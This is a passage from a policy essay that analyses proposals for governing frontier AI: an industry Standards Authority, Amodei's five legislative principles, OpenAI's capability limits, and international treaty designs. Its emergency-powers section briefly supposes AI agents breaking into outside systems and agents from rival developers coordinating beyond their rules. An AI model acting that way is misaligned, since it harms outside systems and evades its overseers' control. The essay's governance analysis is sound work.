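The federal government would have overseen Hassabis's proposed body, as it does FINRA. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Officials drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, as Li Jia reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and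 Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight and open the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

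According to Li Jia's summary of that article, the Standards Authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- accredit independent auditors.

Spelling out existing promises could be the most useful of these at first. Many of them, such as the 2023 White House commitments, are too vague for outsiders to check easily. A shared definition would let auditors at Google and OpenAI check the same thing. It would also make a breach easier to prove, even if the Standards Authority couldn't punish it.

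A small body run by the people who build the models could also move faster, revising its standards every few months. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford University, explains that recognised bodies approve international standards by consensus, draw on decades of practice, and update them every few years. Frontier developers don't have that experience, and a standard for their models could be badly out of date before its first review.

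But none of the functions reported in September limits the pace of development, so a developer could meet every standard on the list and still build its next model as fast as possible. Hassabis's July proposal included coordinating a slowdown, the part that matters most for pacing, but the later plan seems to have left it out.

Testing before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside a company, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now appearing earlier, during development. It wants to help the industry work out best practices that could later become formal standards, but it isn't trying to make them compulsory.

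### Who would run it, and who would have to join?

In September the three companies were still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. Candidates included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and leads METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Li Jia notes that nobody had yet approached some of the candidates.

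Barnes and Christiano know a lot about testing AI models, but both would have conflicts of interest. Barnes's organisation, METR, might apply to the Standards Authority for accreditation, and Christiano would help to set standards for OpenAI. They could stay out of decisions that affected their own organisations. A safer arrangement would also copy FINRA's board, where members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

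The working group hadn't decided whether the Standards Authority should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that already does some testing. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted the new body to add its own. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the Authority's enforcement powers were also undefined.

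Membership was also undecided. The group didn't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models (models that anyone can download), but their models could still come under the standards if they became capable enough. The Standards Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models needed assessment, but Meta could ignore the decision unless it had agreed to join or was legally required to comply.

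The Standards Authority doesn't appear to have opened by early December 2026. One news aggregator said in October that it had launched, but the three companies don't seem to have announced this. On 2 December, *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, said the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay had produced "no new laws, no real enforcement". The companies could still meet their target of early 2027.

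The delay affects the White House Accord, whose signatories have until the end of December to hire outside auditors. If the Standards Authority opens in 2027, it will have to decide whether to accredit auditors that its founders have already chosen. Refusing to accredit one would be an early sign that the Authority is independent of its founders.

### Is it different from the industry's existing body?

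Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised technical tests and a public library of solutions. The Forum now says it identifies best practices, advances research and helps companies and others share information. According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, a company that wants to join must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and be willing to contribute to joint projects.

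| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Developers that meet its criteria | Undecided | Almost every firm that trades for the public |
| Main work | Research, best practice and sharing information | Testing support, incident rules and accrediting auditors | Writing rules, examining firms and punishing breaches |
| How it can punish | It isn't set up to punish members | Undecided | Fines, suspension and expulsion |
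| Who supervises it | Its members | No government role planned | The SEC |

The Standards Authority would go further than the Frontier Model Forum if it could refuse to accredit an auditor or publish the name of a company that failed a test. Someone who had worked with the forum doubted that this would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern. Amodei has also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

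Governments could give the Standards Authority real power without taking it over. Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission audits from 2028. If Illinois accepted only auditors that the Standards Authority had accredited, every developer covered by the law would have to meet the Authority's requirements, including developers that had refused to join. The Authority would then be closer to FINRA, and the state would need to supervise it as the SEC supervises FINRA.

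### Would it shut out smaller rivals?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Some people in the industry also worry that the Standards Authority would make it harder for newcomers, especially open-model developers, to compete or to influence the standards.

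Fixed costs would burden smaller companies most. If testing and audits cost $30 million a year, a developer with $60 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while one with $300 million would spend 10 percent. David Sacks made a similar complaint about the law that Amodei proposed in November. He said that big laboratories could absorb such costs, but that the rules wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

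Supporters reply that they want to cover only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so most small companies would never have to pay for a test. AI safety advocates also point out that small models can be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download and modify them. These replies partly conflict, because exempting every small model would protect small companies but leave out some of the models that worry the advocates. A threshold based on what a model can do, whatever the size of its developer, would deal with part of the problem, and charging fees in proportion to revenue would deal with much of the rest.

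Open models need somewhat different rules. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it after an accident, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This makes testing before release more important for open models, because their developers can do less in response to an incident report. If only companies with closed models write the standards, they may require safeguards that no open model could have, because they depend on controlling access.

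Cohere's later actions suggest that smaller companies will accept common standards under other arrangements. In November, Cohere and the French developer Mistral signed the Paris call, whose signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Before it decides whose models to test, the Standards Authority could meet part of Gomez's objection by giving smaller and open-model developers seats on the committee that sets its thresholds.

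## What can a governing body do that verified commitments cannot?

The Standards Authority couldn't stop a developer determined to build a dangerous model, because the developer could resign. Amodei wants Congress to give a public authority the power to stop such a developer. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would rather have developers agree on common limits. The two sides published their proposals within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Twelve days earlier, advisers to California's governor had recommended that the state take powers much like those Amodei wants.

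A governing body could revise rules as AI changes, settle disputed findings, bind developers that refuse to sign an agreement, act in an emergency, and protect people who have no say in the agreement. Developers may struggle to do these things by agreement, but a mechanism narrower than a governing body can often do at least part of what is needed.

### What the November proposals would do

Amodei calls his second essay "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It covers companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and rests on five principles:

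1. Companies assess the risks before they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before they release it. They also publish serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, an authority can block its training, internal use or release under a clear procedure.
3. Companies admit embedded evaluators.
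4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An authority can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted it to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

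The waiting period is the newest part. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The comparison is reasonable because the wait slows a developer fairly little while AI helps only moderately with research, and a great deal once AI does most of the work. Suppose the next model would take 12 months of research with the old model's help, and the newest model doubles the speed of research. Without a wait, the work takes six months. With a 90-day wait, researchers do three months of work at the old speed and the other nine at double speed, so it takes seven and a half months. If the newest model instead makes research ten times faster, the wait stretches the work from 1.2 months to 3.9.

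An agency could make the wait much longer, according to a passage quoted in Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts safety research. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei considers that a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

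Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, which is what a developer in an assurance problem would complain about.

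California's advisers want the state to set minimum standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News. Askell, Brundage and one of the advisers, Gillian Hadfield, co-wrote the 2019 paper on cooperation among developers. The table compares the three proposals, none of which is law.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman | California's advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress and an agency | Developers, by agreement | The state |
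| Who checks | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | They don't say | Independent testers |
| What happens to a developer that ignores the limits | An authority can block training, internal use or release | They don't say | The state can order a shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out the gaps in OpenAI's column and notes that it gives governments no specific role. OpenAI hasn't ruled out such a role. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible.

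### Why someone has to decide what the contract left out

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what the parties must do in every possible situation. Practically every real contract is incomplete. In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that people can't foresee everything, and that some of them will exploit the gaps in a contract. Bargaining over each gap becomes expensive when the parties depend on one another and their circumstances keep changing. They may then do better to put someone in charge, as a company does when it has a manager decide which of two departments gets an engineer.

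Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart made the argument more precise in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They separate the specific rights that a contract lists from the residual rights of control, the rights to decide everything else. For example, if a contract between a power station and a coal mine sets the price and quantity of coal but not how much ash it can contain, the mine's owner decides the ash content.

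In a pacing agreement, each developer keeps residual control over its own models (the right to decide whatever the agreement doesn't cover) unless the agreement gives that right to someone else. If five developers limit the size of their training runs and one of them discovers how to get the same capability from many small runs, it can go ahead. Gaps in the agreement therefore favour whichever developer wants to move fastest.

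Grossman and Hart show that giving up residual control also leaves a party with less reason to invest, because whoever holds it can later take much of the benefit. A developer wouldn't want to spend $1 billion on meeting a safety rule that its biggest rival could rewrite next month. That is a good reason to give residual control to someone who doesn't build AI models. Grossman and Hart were asking who should own a company's assets, so their model doesn't prove that AI developers need a regulator. But the developers would also have to choose who decides when something happens that their agreement doesn't cover.

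### Revising the rules as AI changes

Developers can write some changes into their contract in advance. Suppose they expect algorithms to become three times as efficient every year, and agree to cut a compute limit of 10^26 operations by the same factor each year. After two years the limit would be 1.1×10^25. If efficiency had actually grown fivefold each year, the right limit would be 4×10^24, and the contract would allow almost three times as much compute as it should. If efficiency had only doubled each year, the right limit would be 2.5×10^25, and the contract would allow less than half as much as it should.

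In either case, an agency that could reset the limit at any time would do better than the contract, even if its limit were always off by a factor of two. After only one year, though, the contract's limit would be off by a factor of 1.7 at most, so the developers would be better off without the agency.

An expiry date is therefore a fairly good substitute for a governing body if the developers renegotiate often enough. How well it works depends heavily on what happens if they can't agree on a new limit. If the agreement lapses, the developer that most wants to race can get its way by refusing every proposal. If the old limit stays in force and keeps shrinking, the most cautious developer can do the same. The developers could remove this veto by letting any four of the five set the new limit, but the four could then bind the fifth against its wishes, so the developers would have created a small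 governing body.

The measure of capability sometimes needs revising too. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). On OpenAI's logarithmic version of the scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones.

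Exame explains that perplexity alone would make a poor rule because each laboratory uses different data, and a developer can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing the score from that training. OpenAI also calculates its scores on internal code that outsiders can't see. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Developers could choose the combination together, but they would need to change it whenever one of them found a way to improve its models without affecting the scores, and waiting for an expiry date a year away would take too long.

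### Settling disputed findings

Arbitration works well when the dispute is about a fact. If a company blames an odd power reading on its cooling system, an arbitrator can send an engineer to inspect it. The parties can also agree in the contract that missing records count against the company that should have kept them. This gives the company a reason to cooperate, even though the arbitrator can't search its offices.

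A public regulator can demand records from suppliers and former employees who never signed the commitments, while an arbitrator usually needs a court's help to do so. A regulator can also publish its decisions so that later cases follow the same reasoning, whereas arbitration is often confidential and one arbitrator needn't follow another's decision. Developers could fix much of this by appointing a permanent panel and letting it publish its rulings.

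If a promise is vague, the arbitrator in effect has to make a rule. Suppose a company has promised "adequate" safeguards, and its model resists 98 percent of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. No engineer can establish whether 98 percent is adequate, so the arbitrator would have to choose a standard and apply it to a company that may never have accepted it. Developers therefore need a neutral judge for disputes about facts, but they need a governing body only if they leave the standard for someone else to set.

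### Reaching developers that refuse to sign

According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the White House Accord but argues that one company backing away from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. If he is right, an agreement that covers four of five leading developers may provide much less than four-fifths of the benefit of one that covers all five. Fudenberg and Koh similarly assume that the danger depends on the most advanced firm.

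A developer can influence rivals without binding them. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This approach probably works best for practices that researchers like and that require little sacrifice. A rival that thinks it can win the whole market won't slow down for a year to attract job applicants.

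Suppliers could put more pressure on a non-signatory. A developer needs enormous numbers of chips, and only a few companies make them or rent them out. If all of these companies refused to supply any developer without independent evaluators, a developer outside the agreement would find it very hard to train a frontier model. But each supplier would gain by selling to a developer the others had turned away, so the suppliers would face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. A joint refusal could also break antitrust law, and it would not affect chips that a developer already owned.

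A government could solve the first two problems by requiring the condition by law. It wouldn't need a new agency to inspect AI models, because suppliers could check for an evaluator's certificate. But the law would also bind developers that had refused to agree to the condition. Chip sales make the law easier to enforce, but the power to bind those developers still comes from the government.

### Acting in an emergency

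Developers can agree in advance how to respond to emergencies they can imagine, so that they don't have to argue during the crisis about whether to act. For example, they could agree that if an evaluator confirms that any signatory's agents have broken into an outside system, every signatory will disconnect similar agents from the internet for 72 hours. That would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

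A trigger can't cover an emergency nobody thought of. For example, if agents from two developers start working together in a way that neither developer's rules forbid, no trigger applies. Each developer then decides for itself whether to stop its agents, and one that doubts the danger may keep them running. Developers could give a duty officer the power to order a short halt in such cases. A developer that disobeyed might lose a deposit, but the officer couldn't make it stop.

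California's advisers would let the state order an immediate shutdown, and the FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* warns that writing such a power into law is easier than preparing to use it. Officials need to know what evidence justifies a shutdown, who can order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. A narrow trigger could fail to cover an emergency, while a vague one could let officials shut down a company for other reasons.

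A broad power that expires quickly would reduce both risks. An official could order a shutdown on thin evidence, but the order would lapse after seven days unless a court renewed it. Developers should practise shutdowns in any case. California's advisers also want companies to have verified procedures for containing their models.

### Protecting people outside the bargain

If developers trusted one another completely, they would have little need for evaluators or penalties, but they might still agree to take a risk that the public would refuse.

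Suppose five developers are considering building a model that would earn them $50 billion together. It has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that would destroy all five companies, worth $2 trillion in total, and cost everyone else $20 trillion. The risk would cost the developers $20 billion on average, less than they would earn, so they would build the model. It would cost the rest of the world $200 billion on average, so everyone else would be better off without the model unless they expected at least that much in benefits. No evaluator would report a breach, because all five developers would be keeping their commitments.

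The example's numbers are invented, but developers and politicians already disagree about which risks are acceptable. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and OpenAI says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). In a post quoted by NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be allowed to become. An agreement among laboratories wouldn't give society a way to make that decision.

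Liability is the main alternative. A company that must pay for harm caused by its carelessness has a reason to consider people outside the agreement. This works fairly well for a cyberattack that costs $5 billion, because a leading developer could pay for the damage. It would change nothing in the $20 trillion example, because the disaster already destroys the companies, leaving them nothing more to lose. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized disasters, but no insurer could cover trillions of dollars in losses.

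Amodei wants both liability and regulation. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that liability alone isn't enough, but that a company shouldn't escape it just because it followed the rules. Keeping liability would protect the public if the regulator's standards turned out to be too low.

Outsiders could also become parties to the agreement. In Bangladesh, unions signed the Accord, held half the seats on its committee and took two brands to arbitration. AI developers could offer similar rights to groups representing consumers, workers or the companies that AI agents might attack. But developers would choose which groups to invite, and could leave out anyone who wanted to stop the next model. Elected governments at least have a claim to represent the people developers don't invite.

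Too much caution can also harm the public. A patient waiting for a drug that AI might help discover isn't a party to the developers' agreement either, so a body acting for the public might loosen a limit that suited the companies by keeping newcomers from catching up.

### What could go wrong with a governing body

A regulator may end up serving the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. In a 1971 paper, George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few large companies have a lot at stake and will pay lawyers and lobbyists to influence the rules, while each member of the public has little reason to resist. Agencies also depend on the companies for information and often hire from them. David Sacks made a similar argument when he accused AI developers of wanting a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that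 people accuse Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

AI Central argues that if Congress turned the White House Accord into law, the largest developers would already comply with rules they had helped design, while smaller and open-model developers would have to build the required teams and committees from scratch.

Voluntary commitments don't avoid capture, because developers write all of the rules themselves. A captured law does more damage because it also binds competitors that never agreed to it. Lawmakers can reduce the danger by limiting the law to the most capable models, as Amodei proposes, and by keeping developers from choosing the tests. Exempting less capable models would also save most small developers the cost of complying.

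Critics can also reasonably complain that governments are slow. Amodei himself wrote in June that AI was advancing "at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) adds that the White House may not welcome any bill the new Congress passes. Once an agency exists, it can act faster than Congress, though American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it takes effect. Developers can start checking one another before any of this happens. A voluntary agreement is compatible with a campaign for a law, unless lawmakers treat the agreement as a reason to do nothing.

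When one body sets the rules for everyone, its mistakes affect everyone, but how much this matters depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose each of five developers independently has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious danger in its own model, and a single regulator would have the same chance of missing it in all of them. Without the regulator, the chance that at least one developer misses the danger is 41 percent. If one failure is enough for a disaster, the public is safer with the regulator. But suppose the mistake is to withhold a harmless and useful model. If each developer has a 10 percent chance of making it, the chance that all five do is only 1 in 100,000, while the regulator would deprive everyone of the model one time in ten. Central control is therefore much better suited to dangers that any single developer could unleash than to ordinary product decisions. The calculation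 assumes that the regulator is as good at finding dangers as the companies, which might not be true for years.

The most worrying objection is that whoever can stop the training of any frontier model could use that power to reward friends, punish critics or control the technology. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This concern already applies to a federal licensing system for AI models, described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026). The administration hadn't made the system's framework public by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

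Published rules, written reasons and appeals to a court would limit the abuse of this power, just as the SEC's supervision limits FINRA's abuse of its own. They also take time, so they work less well in an emergency. Leaving the power with companies is also dangerous, because a developer that won the race could control the technology with no say for voters or judges. The choice depends partly on whether people think a government with a veto over AI is more dangerous than a company with the most powerful AI.

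### Three promises and four questions

Four questions help show how far a commitment can work without a governing body. Can other developers see a breach? Can they see it in time? Can they punish it enough to deter it? And can someone judge it without discretion? Discretion here means a choice that reasonable people could make differently on the same evidence. The table applies these questions to a limit on training compute, a fixed 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next, and a promise to release a model only when it is safe.

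| | Training-compute limit | 60- to 90-day wait | "Release only when safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see a breach? | Usually, by accounting for chips | Only with evaluators inside the company | They can see the release, but not whether the model is safe |
| Can they see it in time? | Usually, while forbidden runs need many chips | Only if evaluators check every few days | Often not until the model does harm |
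| Can they punish it enough? | Yes, unless the breach wins the race | Probably, with a longer wait next time | Only partly, through liability |
| Can someone judge it without discretion? | Yes, if the contract defines a single training run | Mostly, but not which models and research count | No |

The compute limit passes most of the test. How quickly rivals must notice a breach depends on how much the cheater gains from it, but a forbidden training run on 10,000 chips would take more than nine months at today's efficiency. The limit still needs regular revision, and better algorithms would eventually let a cheater finish a run before anyone noticed.

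The 90-day wait is hard to verify, even though it only counts days, because outsiders can't see when a company first uses a new model for research. An evaluator with access to job records could check, though someone might disguise research as ordinary programming. A company that breaks the wait for two months before anyone finds out has already gained most of the advantage the wait was meant to prevent. Developers could at least agree on a proportionate penalty, such as two extra days of waiting for every day of early use.

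They would also have to define when the waiting period starts, since companies keep training models after the main training run. They would need to specify which models are "much more capable" and which research counts as safety work. A long list of examples and an arbitrator could settle most of these questions. Extending the wait because a new model looked worrying would require discretion, and Amodei leaves that decision to an agency.

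"Release only when safe" fails the test even if every developer is honest, because two careful companies could look at the same results and disagree about whether to release the model. Replacing "safe" with a list of required evaluations would make the promise easier to judge, but a company could pass them and still release something dangerous. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a company could game risk assessments. He says Anthropic already submits one safety framework to comply with a California law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

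Someone has to decide whether the evidence of safety is good enough. If the developer decides, its rivals and the public have to trust its judgement. If an outsider decides and the developer must obey, the outsider has the main power of a governing body, even if its authority covers only releases.

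## Does the answer change between rival countries?

An American law could make OpenAI wait 90 days before using a new model for research, but it wouldn't bind a developer in Beijing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the gap is still about that size, two 90-day waits would use it up unless Chinese developers waited too.

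An international body gets its powers from the governments it is supposed to restrain, and a government can usually withdraw them by leaving. Companies can't do this to a national regulator, because its powers come from a legislature. An international body can sometimes outvote a member, as the chemical weapons organisation outvoted Syria, but nobody could force the United States or China to obey a vote. Between those two, a body can mostly inspect, report and bring officials together. Each country's restraint depends on seeing that the other is keeping its promise, so they have to rely on verification for much of what a national regulator achieves by giving orders.

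Governments have some advantages over companies in verifying commitments, including satellites, spies and the power to order their own companies to admit foreign inspectors. But a government can promise only what it can make its companies do. The White House Accord is voluntary, so the United States couldn't use it to assure China that Meta would stay under a training limit. To make such a promise, a country needs a domestic law and someone to enforce it. An agreement between countries therefore makes a domestic regulator more necessary.

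### Three designs for an agreement

Researchers have proposed many international agreements on AI. The table compares three that rely on very different kinds of pressure.

| | Conditional safety treaty | Ban on superintelligence | Certification of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A compute threshold that government safety institutes set and revise | Training above 10^24 operations is illegal, and training above 10^22 needs approval | A country's oversight of AI falls below an international standard |
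| Inspector | Safety institutes for models, accredited private auditors for security and management | American and Chinese inspectors, with a shared technical body | An international organisation checks governments, which check companies |
| Penalty | Each government pauses its own developer | Anything from extra monitoring to sanctions, sabotage and military strikes | Other countries refuse the country's AI products and may refuse to sell it chips |
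| Exit | No exit clause | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large chip clusters | The country loses its certificate and the trade that depends on it |

### A treaty that allows training if the risk is acceptable

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and draws on them to propose a treaty. A developer could train a model above the treaty's threshold as long as a government safety institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, was convinced that the risk was acceptable. The institute would examine the model periodically during training, and if it wasn't convinced, the developer's government would have to make the developer pause. Ideally the treaty would cover military models too, and the United States and China would both have to join.

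The threshold matters a great deal, and the reviewed proposals set it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. A single H100 chip could reach the lowest threshold in about a month.

A bigger difficulty is that an institute may get the necessary access and security clearance only for models developed in its own country. American officials would then examine American models, Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, and each side would have to accept the other's results. China had no official safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work. An American agency that clears an American company may look to China like the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out the treaty's verification inspections to reduce this suspicion.

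Neutral inspectors could count chips and confirm that a training run had crossed the treaty's threshold. They would find it much harder to confirm that an institute was right to call the model safe, because tests can't yet establish that. A rival would therefore have to take the institute's decision on trust. The treaty also sets no penalty for a government that fails to pause its own developer.

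### A ban run by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until someone knows how to make it safe. They write in their draft that this could take decades. The draft would ban training that uses 10^24 operations or more, which is less than developers had already used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24).

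A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to submit its code and data beforehand. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could operate only in monitored facilities.

The chip limit is meant to make illegal training too slow to be useful. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than seven months. The draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms and chips, although research bans are among the hardest to verify.

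An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would act only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

For most countries, this council would be a governing body. It could amend the agreement without their consent, and countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips. Between the United States and China, the same agreement would be a verified mutual commitment. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so either of them could block an inspection of its own sites, which an accused country can't do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

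A member that found credible evidence of a forbidden project could also act without the council's approval. It should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the project's data centre, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate if the attack was proportionate. I doubt a nuclear power would keep that promise after an attack on its territory, so the threat is much more believable against a small country than against the United States or China.

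The draft also leaves much of the danger of exposure in place, because the technical body has to pass everything it learns to both governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the agreement would give up the American lead. They allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres, which makes the agreement easier to accept but gives a government an obvious place to cheat.

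A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues concede that this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear treaty and accepted the sanctions. As an alternative, they mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. The switches would make a breach easy to punish, but each country would have to trust the other not to use them in an unrelated dispute.

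Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would object to Taiwan signing an AI agreement as a country. Although Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear treaty, it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the case for such a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It finds that the book supports its claim of danger much more fully than its call for the treaty, or for enacting it now. Scher and colleagues do give reasons for acting early. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to monitor how people use it as well as how developers train new ones, which is more invasive and might be impossible.

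That argument has become more urgent, but it also counts against their own draft. In August 2025 they thought monitoring training could be enough, because existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that current models already speed up AI research a great deal. An agreement signed today would probably have to control what existing models do, which is much harder than monitoring training, the task they designed their draft for.

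### Certification backed by trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's government oversees its AI developers well enough. To put pressure on the rest, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

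Aviation and finance work similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits governments. The United States separately assesses countries against those standards. When it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until it restored the rating two years later. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then deal with those countries more cautiously.

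Normally each country would prefer others to take on the burden of punishing an offender. Trager and colleagues propose reversing this incentive by making enforcement a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from an uncertified neighbour could lose its own certificate, so countries could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

Suppose a country earns $80 billion a year from exports that contain AI, and would gain $30 billion a year by leaving its developers unregulated. If certified countries buy a quarter of those exports, remaining uncertified costs it $20 billion a year, so it stays out. If they buy half, remaining uncertified costs it $40 billion, so it should join. But if it expects unregulated AI to be worth $500 billion a year, losing every export market wouldn't be enough to persuade it. Certification is therefore more likely to persuade a country that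 wants to sell AI products than one that expects to win the AI race.

The financial rules also show how hard it is to press a large country. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't blacklist the country. Certification would be hard to enforce at the border too, because customs officers can't easily tell whether a company used a foreign model to design a machine or write its software.

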